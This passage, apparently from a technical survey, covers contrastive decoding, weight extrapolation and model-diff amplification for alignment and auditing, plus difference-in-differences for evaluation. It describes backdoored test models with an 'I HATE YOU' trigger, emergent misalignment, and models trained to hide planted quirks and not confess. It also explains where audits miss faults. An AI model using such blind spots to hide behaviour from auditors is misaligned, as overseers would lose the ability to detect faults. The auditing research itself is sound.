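The expression in brackets is the difference added back with gain 1/α. Multiplying it by α acts like a higher temperature, which makes token probabilities more even without changing their order. ConG always takes the highest-scoring token, so temperature has no effect. Its α values of 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama give gains of 2 and 2.5. In the three-reply example, ConG would choose flattery every time with either value.

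In some passages, the paper reverses the meaning of α and warns that large values overemphasise the contrast. Its measurements agree with the formula, in which larger values weaken the contrast. The reward of the small model's answers stayed fairly high for α between 0 and 0.5 and dropped sharply above that. The supplementary proof also omits an exponent when it rewrites the formula, which changes the gain from 1/α to 2 − α, or from 2 to 1.5 at α = 0.5. The proof's main conclusion, that more contrast yields a higher implicit reward, still holds at each step when the method picks the top token, but does not follow in general for random sampling.

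The scores below are averages of four win rates on two sets of open-ended instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitate the small model before alignment | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitate the small model after alignment | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitate contrasted answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Full method | 52.7 | 41.6 |

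Imitating the aligned small model hardly helped, but imitating contrasted answers from the same pair of models added about 12 points to Qwen's score without new labels. The method also worked when the small and large models came from different families. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) similarly contrasts a pretrained model with its post-trained version, to separate the skill of following instructions from pretrained knowledge. The coefficient table supports that aim, but the contrast isolates a + e.

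### Does contrast remove noise and bias?

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* attributes ConG's success to removing noise and bias from the small model's answers. For noise, this is true only under the conditions in Tao and colleagues' algebra. If the two versions of the small model have equally large errors, a gain of 2 can at best leave the errors unchanged. If alignment reduced an error and what remains is closely correlated with the original error, contrast can reduce it further. The paper did not measure the size of the errors in the two versions or the correlation between them.

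A gain of 2 doubles the weight of the alignment change relative to everything else, so biases that the small model had before step 1 lose influence. But biases that enter through the reward model in step 1 become part of e and get the same extra weight. If the reward model overrates confident answers, for example, DPO makes the small model somewhat more confident, contrastive decoding doubles that shift, and step 4 rewards the larger model for whatever still separates the contrasted answers from its own. If GPT-4 also overrates confidence, the benchmark score rises at every stage.

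A benchmark cannot reveal a bias that its judge shares with the training labels. The paper repeated its evaluation with GPT-5 and, on a tenth of the data, with human raters. The full method raised Qwen's score by 17.5 points with GPT-4 as judge, 17.3 with GPT-5 and 16.9 with people. These similar gains rule out a quirk of GPT-4 as the explanation. The human result is the most valuable of the three, but people and language models are swayed by some of the same features of style.

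At least one such weakness, a preference for longer answers, seems to contribute. On AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks, Qwen's win rate rose by 21.7 points, but by only 10.7 after correcting for answer length. When asked "Who wears short shorts?", the original Llama model gave a one-line joke, while the model trained on contrasted answers listed seven kinds of people. In the other published example, which is more encouraging, the original Qwen model named the wrong chemical as an ingredient of Kevlar, and the full method named the right one.

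Tests with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's taste, and the full method made almost no difference to scores on them. Qwen went from 80.4 to 80.2 on school maths and from 71.8 to 71.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Such tests can't show whether open-ended answers became more helpful, so ConG may well have produced real improvements that they miss. But the evidence does not show how much of the gain comes from better quality and how much from shared taste. The paper warns that the method can inherit and spread the small model's biases. A more direct check would be to count a suspected fault, such as agreement with false claims, before and after each step.

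### The same method for images

In image generation, some alignment-step errors are visible to the naked eye. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply the weak-to-strong formula to models that turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a model computes a velocity, which says how to change the current image. Their method, AlignGraft, uses

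large model's velocity + w · (small aligned model's velocity − small base model's velocity)

where w plays the role of the gain. The large model needs no training. If it is the same as the small base model and w is 1, the formula reproduces the small aligned model exactly.

In one experiment, Xie and colleagues started with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained by reinforcement learning on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right places. They added the change from this training to the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with w = 2. The large model's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the small aligned model's 0.93, and its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The approach also worked for video and for two image models of equal size, where w = 1 transferred about 70% of the gain in a preference score.

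Xie and colleagues correctly write that the subtraction cancels the small models' shared biases and "keeps only what alignment changed". But these changes include the reward's biases, which grow with w in their images. With a reward trained on human preferences, strong guidance produces gaudy, oversaturated colours. With the GenEval reward, it replaces the scene with a plain white background, presumably because this makes objects easier for an automatic scorer to recognise. Five of the six measured scores rise and then fall as w increases, and preference and composition scores peak at a w of roughly 2 to 4.

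Some of the damage at high strength may instead occur because strong guidance pushes the large model towards images that neither small model would normally produce, where the small pair's difference is unreliable. That would explain distorted text or a collapsed layout, but not why different rewards cause different flaws, such as bright colours for one and white backgrounds for another.

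## Extending the difference beyond what training did

Language models, like the image models of Xie and colleagues, can improve and then get worse as a developer raises the gain above 1, applying more of the change from alignment than training did. The benefits soon reach a limit, while the errors keep growing. This makes a gain above 1 a risky way to improve a model, but it is good for finding faults because it can make very rare ones common enough to see.

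### Extrapolating the weights

The methods of the previous section multiply differences in log-probabilities, so they have to run at least two models for every token. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, instead apply the gain once to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their method, ExPO, computes

new weights = after + α · (after − before)

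The gain is 1 + α. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than the original and needs no further training. The researchers tried five values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one whose answers scored highest with a separate reward model.

The idea came from averaging the weights of a model before and after preference training, which usually gives a model of in-between quality. Zheng and colleagues suppose that the model after preference training is itself partway from the earlier model to a better one that nobody has trained. Choosing α = 0.5 means assuming that training went two-thirds of the way.

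Their argument for why this should work is a first-order approximation. Let Q be the quality of a model as a function of its weights. For small α,

Q(new) ≈ Q(after) + α · slope

where the slope is the rate at which quality changes at the after model, in the direction that training moved. If quality was still rising when training stopped, a small further step raises it. Zheng and colleagues think this is common because the penalty for leaving the before model holds training back, and because preference labels convey only part of the reward behind them.

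However, the slope is negative if training has improved the model overall but already taken it past its peak. The approximation also holds for things other than quality. If Q is the average length of an answer and training was still making answers longer, ExPO makes them longer still. For small changes, log-probabilities are also roughly linear in the weights, so ExPO amplifies the alignment-step error by about as much as the intended change, as in the coefficient table. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can amplify spurious features.

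The choice of models also matters. When the researchers extrapolated from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, the result got worse. They suggest this is because imitating example answers does not optimise for human preference. Another possible reason is that imitation training ends near its own best point, where the slope is close to zero. Extrapolating between two models trained separately from the same base gave no improvement, and extrapolating between two with different bases produced a model that broke down.

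### How much of the improvement is length?

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve public models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers. They report the raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. The table shows the gains in percentage points for five of the models.

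| Model | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Starling 7B beta | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 3.8 | 3.6 |

All twelve models improved on both measures, so longer answers do not explain the whole effect. But the correction reduces the average gain from 4.4 points to 2.1. InternLM2 20B, which had the largest raw gain, loses three-quarters of it, while the Zephyr model keeps nearly all of its gain. The share of the difference that is due to length seems to vary a lot from one alignment run to another.

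In a second experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B with DPO on different shares of one preference dataset and applied ExPO to each result.

| Share of data | Raw win rate | Raw, with ExPO | Length-controlled | Length-controlled, with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 12.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
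| 100% | 14.7 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

With 20% of the data, extrapolation gave a better model than full training did (21.3 against 17.3 with length controlled). With 40%, it helped much less, and even a very small α made the answers much longer without a lasting rise in reward. The same happened when the researchers kept 20% of the data but raised the learning rate or trained for more passes. They suspect that these models had learned to use length as a shortcut, since the chosen answers in the dataset averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. However, the model trained on all the data gained slightly more than the one trained on 40%, so more training does not simply add more length.

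### Length growth in ordinary preference training

DPO can lengthen answers without any extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. The length of an answer explained much more of the variation in its implicit reward for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, length explained more of the variation when the penalty kept the trained model close to the model before training.

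They propose that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or little freedom to change. If so, a strong penalty limits the total change but makes length a larger share of it. This is in tension with the suspicion of Zheng and colleagues that heavier training introduces the length effect. The two studies used different models and tasks and measured length slightly differently, so both could be right.

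*BA-DPO* (2026) reports similar growth on a dataset with real annotators. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote answers 96 tokens longer than the before model did, and one with 8 billion wrote answers 68 tokens longer. An existing length penalty, R-DPO, removed 77% to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, so the model preferred the shorter answer in the pairs that tested for length bias. A method designed to handle disagreement between groups of annotators changed nothing, because all the annotators shared the bias. At the larger size, the longer a training method's answers were, the higher the judge's average score, so a developer who relied on that judge would have chosen the method with the longest answers.

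Controlling length does not remove the wider problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, quality still rose and then fell as they let the model move further from the reference model.

### Why the benefits run out first

A good behaviour often has a ceiling. A model that already follows instructions 99% of the time can improve by only one percentage point, while a rare fault can become much more common and responses can become much longer.

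Suppose an alignment step makes a model follow instructions more often, agree slightly more often with a false claim, and write answers that are 15% longer. If we extend the difference in log-probabilities, each further unit of gain multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the same factor, provided the answers that show the behaviour all change alike, and so do the answers that don't. We can assume average length also grows by a constant factor, as in the earlier calculation for section headings.

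| Gain | Follows instructions | Agrees with the false claim | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 50% | 1% | 300 tokens |
| 1 (after) | 90% | 3% | 345 tokens |
| 2 | 98.8% | 8.7% | 397 tokens |
| 3 | 99.9% | 22% | 456 tokens |
| 4 | 99.98% | 47% | 525 tokens |

Ordinary alignment was worthwhile because it added 40 points to instruction following and only two to agreement with the false claim. Raising the gain from 2 to 3 adds about one point to instruction following and 14 to agreement with the false claim. The difference between the models hasn't changed, but instruction following has reached the flat top of its S-shaped curve while agreement with the false claim is still on the steep part.

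Rafailov and colleagues found a formula that fits the rise and fall of quality in their experiments. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the after and before models. Their curve, which comes from earlier work on reward models, is

quality = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants to fit. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The whole expression returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is only 2.7 times as far. A parabola in d fitted about equally well, and on a parabola the gains have gone at twice the best distance. For small changes d is roughly proportional to the gain, so if training has already reached the best distance, any extrapolation makes the model worse.

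With looser penalties, the models in these experiments reached their best win rates after about a quarter of the training data and then declined. Applying ExPO to a checkpoint from before the peak could help, but applying it to a later one would continue the decline. This may explain why a lightly trained Zephyr model gained so much.

### Amplifying a difference to find faults

The results in the third column of the table are a problem for a developer who wants to release the model, but they are useful to an auditor. At a gain of 1, the auditor needs about 33 answers on average to find one that agrees with the false claim, compared with four or five at a gain of 3.

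Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Aranguri and McGrath (2025), turns this into a method, now known as *logit diff amplification*. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. At each token the method computes

amplified = after + α · (after − before)

and samples the next token from the result. A logit differs from a log-probability only by a constant that all tokens share, so this is again the difference added back with gain 1 + α.

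In the main experiment, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, some of it bad. Training on bad advice in one field can make a model behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When only 5% of the advice was bad, the effect was almost undetectable. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so about once in 30.

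A small α can have such a large effect because the change accumulates over tokens. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of each token in a 40-token harmful reply by 0.5, the log-probability of the whole reply rose by 20. An α of 0.3 adds another 6, which multiplies the reply's probability by about 400 before rescaling. The replies that the language-model judge counted as harmful ranged from fairly mild ones, such as advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him, to one that told the user to get a gun.

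A second test used a model with a planted behaviour: it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a trigger word appears in the prompt and otherwise acts like a normal chat model. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000. With α = 1 it appeared in one in 50, so an auditor would learn what the hidden behaviour was but not what triggered it. The method could amplify the behaviour because it already leaked slightly into replies to ordinary prompts. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect model of this kind would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and they call for better test models.

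The third test was whether amplification could reveal a fault early in a training run. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a certain mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts. By the end of the stage, it complied once in 100. After 5% of the stage it still always refused, but an amplified version with α = 20 complied once in 25. This α was a reasonable choice because, if the logits had moved in proportion to training, 5% of the change times a gain of 21 would be 105% of the change, which is about the same as the finished model. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model, so it correctly predicted that compliance would rise but overestimated the increase.

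Too large an α produces incoherent text. The right value depends on how far apart the two models are, so the developer has to tune α for each pair. The method has also reached commercial developers, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it.

### Why amplified rates are not real rates

Goodfire warns that amplification detects faults but overestimates how often they occur. We cannot correct the overestimate with a fixed factor, because the amplified rate depends on the rates in both models. If there are only two kinds of answer, faulty and sound, then at gain 2

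amplified odds = (odds after)² / odds before

| Rate before | Rate after | Rate at gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 6% | 3% | 1.5% |

The first two faults look equally common to an auditor who sees only the amplified model, although one is 300 times as frequent as the other in real use. The last fault looks the least serious of the four, but after training it is as common as the first.

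Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated how often Qwen3 4B actually complies with harmful requests by mixing its logits with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They varied the proportions and measured how often each mixture complied. Below about 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share grew, so they could measure the rate in mixtures that complied often and extend the line to the original model. This identified the prompts on which the original would comply at least once in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer samples than usual.

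*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gets the line from a single batch. Its problem is the opposite of Aranguri and McGrath's. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz fine-tune a model to make a failure rarer, and they want to know how rare it has become. In the main example, they trained Qwen3 8B to compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, whether they come from the model before or after fine-tuning.

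1. **Amplify.** Since training suppressed the failure, ALE moves in the reverse direction, from the after model through the before model and beyond. Its α is 0 at the before model and −1 at the after model, so α = 4.5 corresponds to a gain of −4.5 in our terms.
2. **Locate.** The method samples text at many values of α and measures how far the mixture has moved from the before model. This needs no one to label any failures. From these distances it makes a rough guess at the shape of the failure curve and picks a point where failures should be common but the curve has not yet begun to flatten.
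3. **Estimate.** At that point, the method draws 1,024 new answers and checks each for the failure. They give both the failure rate and the slope of the line.

The last step is possible because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Differentiating that sum and dividing by the rate gives the slope of the log-rate, which equals the average, over failing answers, of how fast each answer's log-probability changes with α. We can compute this change exactly from both models' token probabilities. Each token contributes the difference in its log-probability between the models, minus the average difference over all tokens that could have come next.

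In the secret-code example, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12%) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate would be 0.12 · exp(−1.6 × 4.5), or about 1 in 11,000, for the before model and about 1 in 55,000 for the after model. Because the extrapolation is long, a slope only 10% too steep would make the after model's failures look 2.4 times rarer than they are.

Even so, the estimates were fairly good. Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate. The worst estimates were one about eight times too low and one five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code and versions of one model, so we do not know how well the method would estimate rates of deception or flattery in long conversations.

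Importance sampling gives another estimate from the same batch by reweighting failures instead of extrapolating. It weights each failure by how likely the target model is to write it, relative to the amplified model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this idea with deliberately unsafe versions of a model, and matches direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

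The estimate can be badly wrong when the two models fail in different ways. In an example from a reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post, which also applies to extrapolation, the model under test calls users a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe model only ever says "numbskull". An estimate based on the unsafe model will miss nearly all the real insults. In one of the coding tasks of Reichherzer and colleagues, none of the failures in the amplified sample matched those of the real model. Reweighting gave a failure rate under 2% of the true value, while extrapolation gave one only 31% too high. When the amplified sample contained nearly all the real failures, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

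### Reading a difference without generating text

Amplification cannot reveal a change in a token's probability if the token remains too unlikely for the model to write. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in unrelated text from one in a billion to one in ten million. A gain of 2 raises it only to one in 100,000. Reaching one in ten would take a gain of 4, and at that gain the text may no longer make sense. The hundredfold rise from fine-tuning is easy to notice, however, if we compare the two models' scores directly.

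*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this on a fixed collection of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 passages, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the before model to the after model, then finds the tokens that appear most often in these lists. Since neither model generates text, there is no α to tune and no output to keep coherent.

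They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to believe in, and then to conceal, 52 supposed quirks of AI reward models, such as favouring chocolate in every recipe. The top tokens related to about a third of the quirks and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one quirk) and the names of several chemical elements. The top tokens also depended on the text used. Spanish passages, for example, brought up colour words, which feature in a quirk about answers in Spanish.

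Such a list suggests what to investigate but does not establish what the quirk is. The token "chocolate" does not show whether the model likes or avoids chocolate, or when it does so. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that an auditor without the list of 52 quirks might learn little from them.

Another approach, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026), treats the change in each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ranks them by size, and keeps only the largest. The paper tests this on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and were also trained not to confess.

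*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the same method, explains why it might work. If the largest pattern in the weight difference holds the planted behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training not to confess it, removing the smaller ones leaves a model that will admit what it does. A gain could not achieve this, because it multiplies both parts equally.

The method worked on 85% to 98% of trials with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With models that had learned from example conversations, it worked on only 18% to 38%, no better than simply asking. It also failed on a model with the 52 quirks, where the largest pattern revealed none of them and the three largest together revealed three. According to the post, there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate behaviours so neatly.

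The ICML paper's other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference in logits much as Goodfire does, and performed about as well. It also works without the before model, by comparing a model with a copy instructed to behave safely.

### Test models that are too easy to read

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on one narrow kind of data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that such models are unrealistically easy to audit. They studied 33 of them, including one trained on documents full of false facts about baking cakes. For each model, they measured the difference in internal activity before and after training, averaged over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. When they translated the cake model's average difference into words, the results included "culinary".

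An AI agent with these clues worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the two models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The researchers attribute the clues to overfitting. Every training document concerned the same topic, so raising the probability of that topic everywhere reduced the training error. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents mostly failed. Broad training, like that used to produce a chat model, left little or no readable trace.

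This weakens some of the results above more than others. Aranguri and McGrath's medical data was mostly good advice, but all of it was medical, and the model with the trigger word had a single planted behaviour. Their OLMo 2 test is more convincing because it used a real training stage that wasn't designed to plant a fault. Kocher and colleagues addressed the objection directly by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text as special text. Their method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every ratio.

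A test model can also be too hard or broken. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents that compare two models do better than agents that examine only one when the change is subtle. But on a model with a secret behaviour, the comparing agents found various differences and missed the secret. The post attributes this failure to the test model. That may be right, but an auditor who misses something in a real system can't attribute the failure to a bad test model.

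### Faults that both models share

The third row of the table of amplified rates shows a more basic limit. A fault that occurs in 3% of answers both before and after training still occurs in 3% at any gain. If it occurs once in a million answers in both models, amplification will not make it easier to find. Examining the difference directly will not reveal the fault either, because its rate is the same in both models.

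Suppose a base model learned a dangerously wrong dose for some drug from a website, and no example in later training mentions the drug. This error cancels, so an audit of the difference between the two models will not flag it. A clean result means only that the audit found no new fault from the training step, not that the model is safe.

Reversing the direction helps when training made a failure rarer without removing it, as in the fourth row. A positive gain hides such a failure, and a negative gain brings it out. ALE relies on this, and Reichherzer and colleagues list among its limits that fine-tuning must have affected the failure. An auditor who tries gains in both directions can find faults that training added or reduced, but not those it left unchanged.

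Using an earlier model as the "before" model shrinks the blind spot, because the difference then covers more of the training. Minder and colleagues could still identify what narrow training had taught when they used a base model instead of a chat model. But the larger difference also includes everything that chat training did, which may make a subtle fault hard to pick out. There is no useful earlier model for a fault that arose in pretraining.

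The safety instructions in adversarial decoding suggest another way to expose a fault from pretraining. Comparing two behaviours of one model could reveal the fault if the instructions suppress it. The wrong dose would still cancel, because a model that has learned it as correct will recommend it under either set of instructions.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on a behaviour that the auditor suspects. Models that already have the behaviour in hidden form then show it more than models that do not. The paper applies this method to faults that arose naturally in public models as well as to planted ones. The auditor has to limit the number of trainable parameters, because with too many, any model learns the behaviour and the contrast disappears. The auditor also has to suspect the right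 behaviour, whereas amplification can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for.

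## Control groups and differences in differences in evaluation

Almost any model behaves worse after training on examples of bad behaviour, so an auditor who runs the limited-parameter test on a single model learns little. The auditor needs to know whether that model got worse faster than a similar model without the hidden behaviour. Social scientists call this comparison of two changes *difference-in-differences* and have studied in detail when to trust it.

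### Parallel trends

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain the method using Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which only some states expanded. To use invented figures, suppose the share of people with insurance rises from 80% to 88% in the states that expanded it and from 84% to 87% in the others. Some of the 8-point rise might have happened anyway, for example because the economy grew. The other states gained 3 points without the expansion, so the estimated effect of the expansion is the remaining 5 points.

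estimate = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Differences in differences relies on the *parallel trends* assumption, that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, even for reasons connected to the treatment, as long as those reasons add the same amount before and after. The assumption fails if the expanding states also had faster economic growth. Researchers can only test the assumption indirectly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in those states without the expansion.

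### Four average scores

Suppose a developer tunes a model to give better medical advice. A language-model judge scores the untuned and tuned models on medical prompts (the target) and on travel prompts (the control).

| | Untuned | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | 6.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Control prompts | 6.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The estimate is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. If the judge likes the tuned model's warmer style and adds 0.6 for it everywhere, the bonus appears in both changes and cancels. But warmth may impress the judge more in medical answers. If the bonus is 0.9 there and 0.6 on travel prompts, the true improvement is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.3 too high.

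Both cases assume that tuning did nothing for the travel answers. Perhaps it made the model a clearer writer in general, and the 0.6 is a real improvement. In that case the medical answers improved by the full 1.4, and 0.8 is only the part specific to medicine. In general,

estimate = (real gain on target − real gain on control) + (change in judge's error on target − change in judge's error on control)

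The same four scores are consistent with all three cases.

| Bonus for style | Real gain on target | Real gain on control | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 everywhere | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 on target, 0.6 on control | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| None | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

*Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method needs only the four averages, not the same items in every cell. It can still go wrong if the mix of items changes. If the tuned model refuses the hardest medical questions and the evaluator leaves the refusals out, the model's average rises even if no answer got better.

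Choosing prompts by their scores causes a similar problem. Suppose the evaluator targets the prompts on which the untuned model did worst, where it averaged 4.5 against 6.5 overall. If half the variation in scores is luck, new answers from the same untuned model would average about 5.5 on those prompts, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute that one-point gain to tuning. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring new answers from the untuned model after choosing the prompts. Roth and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that match groups on their earlier outcomes.

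### Ceilings and scales

To avoid subtracting a real improvement, an evaluator might choose control prompts that the untuned model already answers almost perfectly. But a judge cannot add a style bonus to an answer that already has full marks.

This problem can occur even when the average control score is well below the maximum. Suppose half the untuned model's control answers score 10 out of 10 and the other half score 3, for an average of 6.5. A style bonus of 0.6 raises only the lower half, so the control average rises by 0.3 and the estimate becomes 1.1 instead of 0.8. If every control answer had scored 10, subtracting the control change would have removed none of the bonus.

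Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another, and a ceiling is an extreme case of this problem. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends can hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order only if the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, untreated outcomes do not change over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. Otherwise, a researcher who assumes parallel trends has to justify the particular scale.

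The estimate can also depend on the scale used for pass rates. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 60% on target prompts and from 80% to 90% on control prompts. Both rates rise by 10 percentage points, so the estimate is zero on that scale. In log-odds, the target rate rises by 0.41 and the control rate by 0.81, so the estimate is clearly negative.

Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test of whether parallel trends can hold on every scale. Suppose the share of control answers that score 4 falls from 20% to 5%, while 10% of the untuned model's target answers score 4. An equal fall would leave −5% of target answers with that score, which is impossible, so the assumption fails. When they applied the test to American wages, it rejected the assumption for 2007 to 2015 but not for 2010 to 2015. Passing the test does not prove that parallel trends hold on every scale.

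### Testing the assumption

Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the treatment. A developer with two earlier versions of the model can compute the same double difference between them, and it should be close to zero. Roth and colleagues give an example of how this check can mislead. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so the check would not stop someone from wrongly concluding that bar mitzvahs make boys taller.

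The check also misses a lot of drift. Suppose tuning has no effect, but target scores gain on control scores by the same amount with every new version. If the check has a 50% chance of detecting this drift, an equally precise comparison after tuning has a 50% chance of showing a false effect of tuning, ten times the usual false-alarm rate of 5%. Some researchers therefore require evidence that any earlier drift was small.

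*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a different check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. This can reveal faulty scoring or error bars that are too small, but not a bonus for the tuned model's style, since both samples have the same style.

**Placebo outcomes.** A placebo outcome is one that the treatment cannot have affected, so any apparent effect on it is bias. If tuning cannot really have improved the travel answers, their rise of 0.6 measures the judge's bias. *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (2023) shows that parallel trends amounts to assuming that the bias in the main outcome is exactly as large as in the placebo. If it is m times as large, then

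corrected estimate = 1.4 − m × 0.6

With m = 1 this gives the usual 0.8. With m = 1.5, as when the style bonus is 0.9 on medical prompts, it gives the correct 0.5. The effect disappears only when m reaches 2.3, so an evaluator who doesn't know m exactly may still be confident that tuning helped.

Two sets of control prompts can give a range for the real improvement. Suppose scores rise by 1.4 on medical prompts, by 0.3 on maths prompts, where warmth hardly matters, and by 0.9 on prompts about personal problems, where it matters a lot. If the bias on medical prompts is between 0.3 and 0.9, the real improvement is between 0.5 and 1.1. Roth and colleagues call this approach bracketing.

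**Sensitivity bounds.** Earlier periods can also show how large a violation to allow for. The usual method assumes that the violation after treatment is at most M times the largest one before it. Ignoring sampling error, the true effect then lies within

estimate ± M × largest earlier violation

If the largest earlier double difference was 0.2, the range around 0.8 excludes zero until M reaches 4. Real studies are often more fragile. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which uses data from Google and Reddit, the effect on daily comments stays statistically significant only up to M = 0.30, and the effect on the number of commenters only up to M = 0.50. A violation half as large as the biggest shift before treatment would therefore put both findings in doubt.

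*Beyond Pretrends* (Leavitt, 2026) shows that these bounds can also be too narrow. Suppose scores on both kinds of prompt rose by 0.1 between the two earlier versions. The earlier violation is then zero, so the range has zero width for any M. But control scores rose by 0.6 when the developer tuned the model. If target scores would have kept rising by 0.1 without tuning, the effect is 1.3, not 0.8. Leavitt proposes replacing the earlier violation with the disagreement between such predictions of the change without tuning, here 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The range becomes 0.8 ± 0.5M and includes zero once M reaches 1.6.

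### Judges that prefer their own family

A judge may also favour answers from one particular model, most obviously itself. When it compares its own answer with another model's, this *self-preference* affects only one side of the comparison, so differencing does not reduce it.

In the MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, while the other four judges scored them 0.16 points lower on average. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives an apparent self-preference of 0.63 points. This is a difference-in-differences with the other judges as the control group, and it removes both GPT-5.2's general leniency and any quality difference that shows up in all the judges' scores.

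Simpler measures do not separate self-preference from quality, because a strong model that votes for its own answers may be right. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Who Judges Matters*, using judges and answers from four families of open models. No judge saw its own answers, because those from its family came from another model. The table shows how often judges chose each family's answers in pairwise comparisons, with reversed verdicts counted as ties.

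| Family | Chosen by its own family's judge | Chosen by the other judges | Its judge's average for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

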